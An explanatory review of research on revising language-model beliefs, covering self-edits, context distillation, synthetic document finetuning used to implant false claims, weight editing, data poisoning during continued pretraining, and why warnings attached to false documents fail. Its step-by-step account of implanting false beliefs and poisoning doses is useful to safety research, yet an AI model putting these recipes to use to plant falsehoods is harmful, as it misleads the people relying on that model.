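Training on a single document often achieves very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and then asked it questions about each passage without showing the passage. Accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 32.7% for the original model. The model could understand the passages when they were in the prompt.

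One reason is that this training rewards the model for predicting the passage's wording. Training on "Bakers set their ovens to 350°F" makes the model more likely to write "350" after "Bakers set their ovens to", but may not change its answer to "How hot should my oven be?" *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that models take longer to learn unfamiliar facts than familiar ones, and that they can recite a newly learned fact more easily than they can combine it with others.

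Learning many corrections at once causes a further delay. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns n new facts while confidently predicting wrong answers for all of them. At each moment, the internal representation h of fact b changes by approximately

−(1/n) δ_b − α δ̄

where δ_b is the error on that fact, δ̄ is the average error over all the new facts, and α measures how similar the facts look inside the model. With 1,000 facts and an α of 0.1, the average error has 100 times the weight of the fact's own error. The model therefore learns what the corrections have in common long before it learns the right answer to each question. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar order in practice: a model learned the format of a question-answering task in the first one or two passes over the data, and only then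 began to learn the new facts.

### Having the model rewrite the document

Zweiger and colleagues' method, SEAL, has the model write its own training data from the passage and then trains it to write more useful data. Their name for the data is a self-edit. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and lists its implications.
2. In an inner loop, the experimenters fine-tune a LoRA adapter on the passage and these implications, then test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it.
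3. In an outer loop, they use the test score as a reward. For each of 50 passages the model writes five self-edits, and the experimenters test each one in three separate training runs. They keep the best of the five and fine-tune the model to write self-edits like it.

They ran the outer loop twice. Each round required 750 small training runs and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms had proved unstable, so they used this simpler approach of imitating the best samples. They then tested the method on 200 new passages, either training on one at a time or on all of them together:

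| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Rewriting a passage as implications clearly helps, although the implications contain no evidence beyond the passage. The rewriting presents the same facts in more forms, some of them closer to the questions. The evidence that the trained model writes better data than GPT-4.1 is weaker. The trained model leads by 0.7 points on single passages, which chance could easily produce with 974 test questions, though its lead is larger when the model trains on all 200 passages together.

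The choice of prompt mattered as much as the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, accuracy on single passages was 49.4%. Asking for a long list of implications gave 49.3%. Both results were higher than the 47.0% reached after two rounds of training with the original prompt. The outer loop still improved results with the better prompts, raising accuracy with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%.

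The outer loop trains the model to write useful training data, while the passage determines which claims that data contains. The reward depends on reference answers that agree with the passage, so data written from a passage recommending 450°F would get the same reward if the reference answers matched it. The need for reference answers also limits where the method can be used, since most documents do not come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt.

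A model can also learn from questions it writes and answers itself. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented but plausible news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model must work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Models with at least three billion parameters usually answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after simple fine-tuning on it. The researchers then trained each model on paraphrases, implications, or question-answer pairs that it had written from the news. It wrote each answer in a new conversation with the news in the prompt. The question-answer pairs worked best, and with them larger models came close to their in-prompt accuracy in mathematics and coding.

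Questions and answers had been the weakest of the prompts tried with SEAL, scoring 37.3% before the outer loop. The difference may be because SEAL's model turned the passage into questions and answers in a single text, while Park and colleagues had the answers written separately.

They also found that the model learned almost nothing when the news appeared before the question in the training text. The model could already predict the answer from the news, so training had little error to reduce. They call this contextual shadowing and point out that textbooks often state a fact and then apply it, which would make them poor training data for learning to apply the fact.

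SEAL works much less well when a model has to absorb one passage after another. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, put 100 passages through it in sequence. The model answered 13.7% of questions correctly straight after training on the relevant passage, and 1.3% of questions on earlier passages by the end. Their own method, SCoL, has the model choose which of its 28 layers to update for each passage, up to a maximum of ten. The reward for a choice is

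accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

SCoL used implications written by a SEAL-trained model, so the methods compared differed only in which part of the model they updated. SCoL's accuracy was 35.4% immediately after each update and 20.5% at the end of the stream of passages. Always updating the last ten layers gave nearly the same final accuracy, 20.1%, but only 28.8% immediately. The original model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly with no training, so by the end of the stream the updated model was less accurate on the earlier passages than it had been before training on them.

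In another test, Wang and colleagues used no reference answers and rewarded updates that made the new text more probable while keeping earlier text probable. On questions about long documents, the updated model scored 42.3%, and the original model scored 38.0% with the full document in its prompt. The test covered only 40 documents.

### Distilling the prompt into the weights

A developer can also train a model to answer as it would if the evidence were in its prompt. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, one model plays two roles. The teacher has the evidence in its prompt and the student does not. Training reduces the difference between their predictions for each token of an answer:

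loss = average over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match.

Distillation is useful for revising beliefs because it can account for the strength of the evidence. Suppose reading about one oven test raises the teacher's probability for 350°F from 10% to 31%, as Bayes' rule requires. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "350°F" keeps pushing the student towards 100%, but distillation stops once the student reaches 31%. The developer could then use the updated model as the teacher, show it a second test, and train the student to 64%.

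However, the updated teacher must not read the first test again, or it may count the same evidence twice. This could happen when the teacher changes during training, as in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), where the teacher's weights are normally a moving average of the student's (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026). If this teacher behaved like an ideal Bayesian, it would raise its target each time it reread the test report. A teacher with fixed weights avoids this.

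Distillation also passes on the teacher's faults. If the teacher still answers 450°F with the evidence in its prompt, the student has nothing to learn from it. A teacher that believes whatever it reads will pass those beliefs on to the student. *iSDFT* (2026) makes a related criticism, that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete target when it might be better to use it only as a direction in which to move the student.

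Another design choice is who writes the training answers. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, compared the options on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. With answers written by the teacher, the student reached 78% accuracy using about a fifth of the training tokens it needed with its own answers. Training on the student's own answers gave better results in the end, probably because they match the situations that arise when it is used.

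Learning from the student's answers is slow because the teacher must continue from whatever the student has written. If the student begins with "Bake at 450°F", a teacher that has read the oven test may still just complete the recipe. On a set of chemistry questions, the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions beyond the 512th token was a seventeenth of its size near the start. Talaei and colleagues therefore let the student write by default but have the teacher supply the next token wherever their predictions differ sharply. This method reached about the same accuracy as training on student-written answers, with 38 to 69% fewer training tokens. For an entrenched belief, the important disagreement might be a single token, such as the "4" in "450".

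### Rewarding outcomes

Outside evidence can also come from testing what a model proposes. A developer could have the model choose a baking temperature, bake a cake and reward the model if the cake is good. Computer programs are much easier to test, so most training of this kind uses code, mathematics or puzzles with answers that a program can check. Repeating the process is legitimate, unlike repeated voting by the model, because each test adds a new observation. The exception is when the tests share a fault, such as a broken oven thermostat.

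An entrenched error can prevent this kind of training from starting. The common method of rescaling rewards within each group of answers works only if the rewards differ. If every answer is 450°F and every cake burns, the model learns nothing. In a group of 16 answers, the correct answer of 350°F will appear at least once 81% of the time if its probability is 10%, but only 1.6% of the time if its probability is 0.1%. Partial credit can help. If the developer scores how badly each cake burns, an answer of 425°F will earn slightly more than 450°F, and the model can move towards the truth in steps.

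Xu and colleagues gave partial credit on their puzzles by dividing the number of hypotheses in both the model's list and the correct list by the number in either. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the rule problems reduced its rate of failing to update after a correction from 60% to 8% on those problems, and training on the circuit problems reduced the rate there from 63% to 16%. The skill partly transferred, as the model trained on rules failed on 21% of circuit corrections and the model trained on circuits failed on 34% of rule corrections. This training could make a model a better teacher for context distillation, though it doesn't revise any particular stored belief.

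Outcome rewards train a model's behaviour but may not change its other statements. A model rewarded for setting ovens to 350°F might still say that cakes bake at 450°F, so a developer needs to test both its actions and its statements.

### When the new claim contradicts an old one

Most of these experiments add facts the model lacked. SQuAD passages supply details it can't reliably recall, and articles about recent disasters describe events it has never read about. Park and colleagues deliberately chose news that did not contradict known facts, although some items replace an old answer, as when an invented sprinter beats Usain Bolt's 100-metre record. Their method helped most in mathematics and coding, where the items mainly introduce new definitions and features. These results don't show how well the methods would work against an entrenched belief.

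O'Neill and colleagues come closer, because most of their invented facts conflict with general knowledge. For example, one says that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. Qwen3-4B answered 4% of questions about such facts acceptably without the fact in its prompt and 91% with it. The researchers trained the model in two ways. One method repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences in a realistic scenario, and contrasts between the new fact and the common knowledge it contradicts.

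They then asked questions that required the model to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, while lenient marking also accepted answers that only stated the fact. After training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the model could often recite the fact without using it. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. More repetition did not consistently help. Training on varied questions that asked only for the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the training data did not need to spell out the fact's consequences.

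The experimenters also trained the model on 20 facts in sequence and then tested the first 19:

| Training for each fact | Strict accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers | 27 to 31%, depending on the loss |
| Varied written examples | 46% |

Whether the model retained a fact depended mostly on how it was trained on later ones. After training on varied examples for ten later facts, it correctly answered 44 to 48% of questions about an earlier fact, compared with 8 to 9% after training on repeated statements of the later facts. The way the earlier fact itself had been trained made no clear difference.

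This is good evidence that varied text helps a model use a fact that contradicts a general rule. But Zorvathine was new to the model, so the model only had to accept an exception and could still believe that ordinary metals melt when heated. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F has to replace that answer to learn that they bake at 350°F. O'Neill and colleagues also supplied statements without supporting evidence, so their experiment tests how well a model learns an assertion, not how it responds to evidence.

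*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the object of each fact with a wrong one, so that the capital of Germany became Paris, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the result. The new facts only partly overwrote the old ones, and the model's recall became inconsistent. It also began to correctly answer 7.1% of the questions it had previously got wrong, even though the training data gave wrong answers to them. The model was very small and had known only 30% of the original facts, so most of the changes did not displace a belief.

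*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) selected facts the model strongly believed, keeping 12 of 20 recent events for which the model clearly preferred the true outcome. It then trained the model on false outcomes to study whether this caused misaligned behaviour. The paper points out that a true update looks the same to a model as a falsehood if it contradicts what the model already knows. That is a reason to include the evidence for a correction in the training data alongside the corrected claim, though these experiments don't test whether this helps.

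Niwa and colleagues' work on suppressing false beliefs remains the closest to correcting natural errors, because it used questions that models had answered wrongly without experimenters inducing the errors. However, the right answers were not new to those models. A direct test would need errors that the pretraining data supports and new documents or measurements that contradict them. It would also need to measure the model's credence before and after training.

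## Training on synthetic documents written around a chosen claim

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), an operator chooses a claim and a model writes the documents used to teach it, with no need for evidence that the claim is true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues refined it that October. Both groups work on AI safety and had reasons to implant falsehoods. A model that has learned wrong facts about a dangerous subject is less useful to someone planning harm, and a model with a false belief about its own situation may misbehave in ways that researchers would otherwise miss.

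### The procedure

For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the steps are as follows:

1. The operator describes, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. Wang and colleagues call this description the universe context. In their cake world, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter. A second description covers the real world, with 350°F and butter at room temperature, and the two together supply the test questions.
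2. A language model reduces the first description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
4. It turns each type into specific ideas. A textbook could become a chapter that teaches apprentices to set a commercial oven.
5. It writes several documents for each idea.
6. It criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and to fit the described world better.
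7. The developer puts the same short tag in front of every document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
8. The developer fine-tunes the target model to predict this text token by token, using LoRA.

The description in step 1 is long because a bare claim leaves too many of its consequences unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Documents with different answers would contradict one another.

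For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each and totaled about 20 million. Writing them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim where it doesn't belong. Training minimises

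loss = − Σ log p(token | tag, earlier tokens of the document)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the document but not those of the tag. The model therefore learns what to write after the tag, and never learns to produce the tag itself. Without these precautions, it also learns that text in general tends to be about the implanted subject. In one example, a model with a false belief about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentions the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy. The precautions made such mentions rarer, although the final models still raised the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original did. The belief itself doesn't depend on the tag, since the model gives 450°F in ordinary conversations that lack it.

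### Where the direction of change comes from

The procedure doesn't check whether the claim is true. If the operator describes a world in which cakes bake at 350°F, the same model will write equally confident documents about that temperature.

The invented support can be elaborate. For the claim about traders and the Fibonacci sequence, the world description includes an analysis of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans. In a sample conversation about cakes for a variant of SDF that trains on chats, the assistant recommends a standard baking textbook as a source for baking at 450°F.

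Under Bayes' rule, documents written around a chosen claim provide almost no evidence for it. Once the operator has chosen 450°F, the documents will support 450°F whichever temperature is right, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Only the operator's choice could be evidence about the temperature, and 40,000 documents add no more to that evidence than one would. The model still changes its answer because training rewards it for predicting the text, regardless of how the text was produced.

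SDF can therefore train a model on outside evidence the operator already has, but it doesn't produce new evidence. It can also introduce new errors. If a developer uses it to correct 450°F to 350°F and the documents cite studies that never took place, the model may come to believe those studies are real. Basing the world description on real oven tests and telling the writing model not to add any others should reduce this risk, though a model writing 40,000 documents will probably still invent some.

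### Editing weights directly

Some researchers have tried to change a claim without writing documents, by finding where a model stores it and altering the weights there. Their methods treat certain weight matrices as lookup tables. When the model processes "the best temperature for baking a cake", it produces an activation k, the key. One of these matrices, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which makes later layers more likely to output "350°F".

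To edit the claim, the method first finds a value v* that would lead to "450°F" instead. It then adds a correction to the matrix, which in its simplest form is

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

so that (W + Δ)k = v*, as required. For a different input with key k′, the edit changes the output by

Δk′ = (v* − Wk) × (kᵀk′ / kᵀk)

The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. An input whose overlap is 0.1 receives a tenth of the change, and one with no overlap receives none. AlphaEdit, the editing method that Slocum and colleagues tested, also removes any part of the correction that would disturb the model's responses to a large sample of other keys.

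This design protects unrelated knowledge, but it may also explain why edits tend to be narrow. The answer to a question about a bakery's maintenance budget should change if cakes bake at 450°F, but the question's key may have little in common with the key for baking temperature. SDF trains the model on the claim in many contexts, so it adjusts the weights for all of them.

AlphaEdit also needs each claim as a subject, an old object and a new object. Slocum and colleagues had to split the world description into single sentences and convert each one to this format. Short sentences worked best but lost their context. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. Adding the missing details made the key less distinct, because the activation at the end of the subject reflects all the words before it. Trying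 many wordings of each sentence brought no consistent improvement.

### How SDF compares with prompts and edits

Slocum and colleagues implanted each of their 24 false claims in Llama by SDF, by AlphaEdit and by the most convincing of 20 system prompts. The prompted and SDF-trained models both used most of the claims in practical tasks and in reasoning about consequences, with egregious claims the main exception. The SDF-trained models did this even though the tasks involved tools and technical requirements and looked nothing like the training documents. A model trained only on English documents agreed with its claim as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as when asked in English. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim and missed the rest.

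The prompted models often abandoned a claim under the adversarial prompt, in the critique test and in debate, while the SDF-trained models mostly kept believing it, again except for some egregious claims. Adding the claim to the system prompt of an SDF-trained model raised belief slightly for subtle claims and for events before the model's cutoff, but substantially lowered it for egregious claims. Perhaps the prompt drew the model's attention to a claim it would otherwise have accepted without scrutiny.

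The adversarial truth probes show that SDF-trained beliefs only partly resemble ordinary knowledge. The probes missed all of the implanted false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it, but they detected most of the other implanted falsehoods, including claims that the models defended in conversation.

Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their strictest test showed the model the true and false accounts side by side, and its agreement with the false one fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. One of the least plausible claims was that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where in the world someone evaluates it.

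The comparison is more informative about prompts than about edits. Slocum and colleagues gave prompting a fair chance by also trying the whole world description, both alone and with 20 sample exchanges. In eight exchanges the assistant accepted the claim, and in twelve it answered unrelated questions truthfully. Neither version worked as well as the best written prompt. However, they used AlphaEdit, a tool for changing single associations, to implant narratives with many parts. A developer who wants to correct one number might get better results from it than this test suggests, although the model would still have to apply the correction to related questions.

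All 24 claims were false, so the test doesn't show how well SDF corrects a false belief. But the beliefs it implanted in egregious claims were brittle, and a true correction may be brittle too if it seems absurd given the model's other beliefs.

### Which properties of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out which properties affect belief:

| Change to the training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
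|---|---|
| More varied documents, same total number | Little on direct questions, but a large increase in related tasks |
| Closer agreement with the world description | Substantial increase |
| Clearer and more direct statements of the claim | Substantial increase |
| More realistic documents | Much smaller effect |
| Famous sources, invented sources or no sources | No difference |
| Everyday words in place of technical language | Lower on some tests |
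| Plain explanatory text in place of documents | Lower |

To test the effect of variety, the experimenters varied the number of prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. A single prompt produced only paraphrases of the world description, but training on these was enough for the model to answer direct questions with the false claim. A developer who tested only direct questions would therefore see no reason to make the documents more varied. O'Neill and colleagues found much the same with invented facts, which models could recite after repetitive training but needed varied training to use.

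It can be hard to get varied documents from a language model. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, report that at one point the documents they generated at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. They fixed this by giving the writing model a list of names and phrases to avoid, and by putting randomly generated names in its prompts.

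The results on consistency came from a deliberately poor set of documents, some of which contradicted the world description or had placeholders instead of names. Better documents would have benefited less, as Wang and colleagues found after fixing a bug in their own work. They had first reported that the revision step substantially increased belief, but the bug had kept the world description from the model writing the first drafts. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision increased belief, while a second made no difference or slightly reduced it.

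The documents' realism seems to matter little. Before this training, Llama rated the documents on many subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. After training, it rated the documents about its implanted claim as more realistic, and for some of the more plausible claims it rated them as more realistic than actual web pages. So either the model does not assess realism during training, or that assessment has little effect on what it learns.

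Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones or to nobody, and the results were the same. This is more surprising, because earlier research had suggested that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. However, every document in these experiments supported the same claim, so the model had no way to learn that some sources were more reliable than others, and the results don't show what would happen if reliable and unreliable sources disagreed. Technical language did help on some tests, particularly the side-by-side comparison, where the two accounts are themselves technical. The versions in everyday language also tended to be more generic, which could account for the difference.

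Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic chats made the model believe the claims as strongly as training on documents did, but only if it was trained on the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Excluding the user's messages, as chat training usually does, made SDF less effective, possibly because the users' questions also take the claim for granted and excluding them leaves less text to learn from.

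### How many documents a claim needs

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. At 10,000 documents, the models mostly gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious claims and improve results on side-by-side comparisons.

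Repeating documents can replace some of this text. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same but used fewer documents, so the model saw each one more often. This made little difference for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the belief rate on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

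Højmark and Scheurer used about 9,600 documents of roughly 2,100 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Keeping the total amount of training fixed, they compared one, three, five and seven passes over the data. Three passes worked best in several experiments, which would mean about 3,200 different documents. This fits Slocum and colleagues' results for plausible claims, provided the documents are varied enough.

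Their main difficulty was that a model could state the claim when asked but ignore it while working on a task. For example, a model trained to believe that European regulators prefer a cautious style of programming might repeat this in conversation but fail to apply it when asked to reorganise some code. Adding documents about that kind of programming work helped, as did leaving out the tag. In some experiments they also left out the web pages. These omissions made the model use the claim more readily but removed the protection against irrelevant mentions. Placing the test prompts at the start of the training documents worked best for some models but made others write like web pages instead of assistants.

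A developer correcting a model's belief about a baking temperature could apply the same lesson by including documents in which programmers write oven software. But the more closely the training documents resemble the test tasks, the less a good result shows about how the model will behave on other tasks. The developer should therefore leave some types of task out of the documents and test the model on those.

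### Larger and better-informed models

Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six false claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with one to 72 billion parameters. Larger models showed stronger belief in the claims on multiple-choice questions and side-by-side comparisons, even though they have learned more facts that conflict with a falsehood. On open-ended questions, belief was already high in the smaller models and stayed about the same as size increased. The researchers think larger models showed stronger belief because they generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. The largest model also showed the strongest belief in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which the researchers trained on synthetic chats.

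A model might also resist the implanted claims if it knew about SDF. To test this, they trained Llama on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' description of the method, after removing any mention of the claims they planned to test, and then applied SDF as usual. They also tried putting the description in the system prompt of a model already trained with SDF. Neither reduced belief in the implanted claims. A model can't tell which of its beliefs came from SDF just by knowing that the method exists, though a more capable model might learn to look for signs.

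The larger models were no more resistant to false claims than the smaller ones, which suggests that size would not stop a model from accepting corrections either. All of these models date from before mid-2025, however, and the experimenters warn that the trend may not continue.

### Contradicting text in continual pretraining

Developers often keep a model current by continuing its pretraining on new text, some of which will be wrong. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied how much wrong text it takes to change a well-established fact. They took questions with undisputed answers and chose a credible wrong answer for each. For example, they replaced "zebra" with "okapi" as the striped animal related to horses, and "puck" with "ball" in a question about hockey. They then had a model write passages asserting the wrong answers in the style of encyclopedias, news reports,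 academic papers, forums and social media. Because of the cost, they trained on only 52 of their 212 subjects.

Four Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters gave the planted answer to 21 to 28% of questions when 10% of their training text was wrong. When half the text was wrong, most of the models gave the planted answer to more than 60% of questions, and when at least 90% was wrong, the range was 79 to 91%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The model with 3 billion parameters resisted best, while the largest gave the most planted answers when nearly all the text was wrong.

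The models also gave fewer unclear answers as the share of wrong text rose. In the three-billion-parameter model, the proportion fell from 35% to 15%. Training had apparently replaced one definite answer with another rather than making the answers less clear.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a small dose. The four shares Churina and colleagues tested did not include zero, so some of the 21 to 28% may be questions that these small models would have got wrong anyway. Increasing the share of wrong text normally also increases the number of wrong passages, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters more than the share when the other text is unrelated, since adding 40,000 web pages to their documents did little to weaken belief. Text that states the correct answer would presumably weaken it more.

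It is also unclear which facts are easiest to overwrite. The models readily changed their answers about the fastest animal and the golf term for one stroke under par, but not about the word for a doctor who operates on patients or the year of a global influenza epidemic. Churina and colleagues conclude that general definitions and common facts are easier to overwrite than specialised facts or those tied to a date. One would expect the opposite if wide support in the training text entrenches a claim. With only 52 subjects, the difference could come from how believable each wrong answer was.

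The wording of the question also affected the results. In an example about the hockey puck, the model gave the planted answer to a fill-in-the-blank question when only 10% of the training text was wrong, but it gave the wrong answer to the same question asked directly only when all of the text was wrong. A developer's estimate of how much wrong text is needed to plant an answer could therefore vary widely with the question format.

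Churina and colleagues also tracked the two answers through the model's layers by converting each layer's activations into word scores. For the striped animal, a model trained on wrong text still scored "zebra" higher in its early layers and switched to "okapi" at about the ninth. For the fastest animal, the preference for "cheetah" collapsed only near the last layer. This method is less reliable in early layers, but the results suggest that training may leave an old answer partly in place and override it in later layers. An error that a developer thinks they have corrected could likewise remain partly in place.

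### Training a model to believe whatever is in a tag

SDF requires a new training run for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model on many tagged false claims so that it will believe any new claim placed in the tag.

They generated a bank of about 10,000 false claims on 31 subjects and trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,025 of them, using up to about 500 documents per claim. They included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim, paired with answers like those the original model would give. In trials without this extra material, the model often asserted false claims even when the tag was missing.

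The number of different claims in training had a large effect. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the original model had a belief rate of 0.09. This rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000, with 100 documents for each claim. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. Adding documents about each claim had a much smaller effect. In a separate experiment with 40 training claims, the share of answers that accepted a new claim without citing the prompt was 0.21 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

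Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. For most classes of claim, the model with the tag reasoned from the claim nearly as often as the SDF models when it estimated quantities or worked out consequences. In practical tasks, it was more likely to mention that the prompt had supplied the claim. It also gave up the claim more often than the SDF models when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag narrowed this gap but did not close it.

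The method worked poorly for claims about events after the model's cutoff, which ordinary SDF implants easily. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes these claims to the prompt because it knows nothing else about the events. Related knowledge may make it easier for a model to treat a new claim as its own.

Some of the published test questions also seem to invite agreement. In one, the tag contains the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015, and the model is asked how many years separate Python from the founding of Facebook "based on this account". A model that answers 11 may only be accepting the question's premise. In another, the model is asked how a supposed discovery about Antarctic ice "would affect" scientific opinion, which it could answer without believing the discovery happened.

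The results were weaker on claims from other sources. Sutradhar and Roger tested 50 false claims from two public datasets. The rate of accepting these claims without citing the prompt rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000. For new claims from their own bank, it rose from 0.54 to 0.76. A 27-billion-parameter model accepted about 90% of new claims after training on 1,000 or more, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow the tag.

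A developer could use such a model to correct many errors at once by listing the right answers in the tag. As with any prompt, the corrections would last only while the tag was present, and a false claim in the tag would change the model's answers just as readily. To correct a belief in the weights, the developer would still have to train the model on documents about that claim.

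## Wording a correction so that training does not teach the error

A developer who wants a model to stop saying that cakes bake at 450°F might collect texts that make this claim, mark each one as false and train the model on them. The model may well come to believe the claim, or believe it more firmly, even though a person who read the same texts would learn that it is wrong.

### Documents with warnings attached

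Slocum and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to weaken their own synthetic documents. They put a sentence at the top of each one saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a second version, they also listed the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference for more plausible ones.

Harry Mayne and colleagues studied the effect in *Negation Neglect* (2026). They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B,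 a large open-weight model, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim, some of which challenged its answers.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| The same documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. The second row shows that the model could understand them, since it mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its context. Belief was about as high when the experimenters also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They found the effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

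Models can also learn bad behaviour from examples that come with a warning. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, each introduced by a warning that models should not respond this way. The model picked up the bad behaviour about as often as a copy trained on the same conversations without the warnings, although some other models did not.

### Which wordings work better

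Other labels did no better than calling a claim false. Mayne and colleagues tried four, including one that described the documents as fiction and one that gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. With each label, a smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12% to over 97%.

Adding the true version of events helped. When the warnings also named the sprinter Noah Lyles as the winner of the race, the average belief rate after training was 39.9%. Belief rates were highest for the more plausible claims. This is a problem for corrections, because a model that already believes an error will presumably find it plausible.

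Putting the negation inside the sentence worked best. The experimenters wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth throughout, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief rates for the two claims they tested were 0% and 7%. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. After training on repeated statements that he was not, the model answered open-ended questions correctly but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. The rate fell to 1.6% when the experimenters excluded words related to dentistry from the training loss, so even a negation inside the sentence can strengthen the association between a subject and the wrong answer.

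Naming the right answer may also keep the model from replacing one error with another. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, for instance "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. When models did handle the negation, they suppressed the original answer and promoted another favourite from the same category, such as "Paris". The experiment tested single questions, not training, but if training on "cakes do not bake at 450°F" works in a similar way, it could leave the model believing that cakes bake at 400°F or 375°F.

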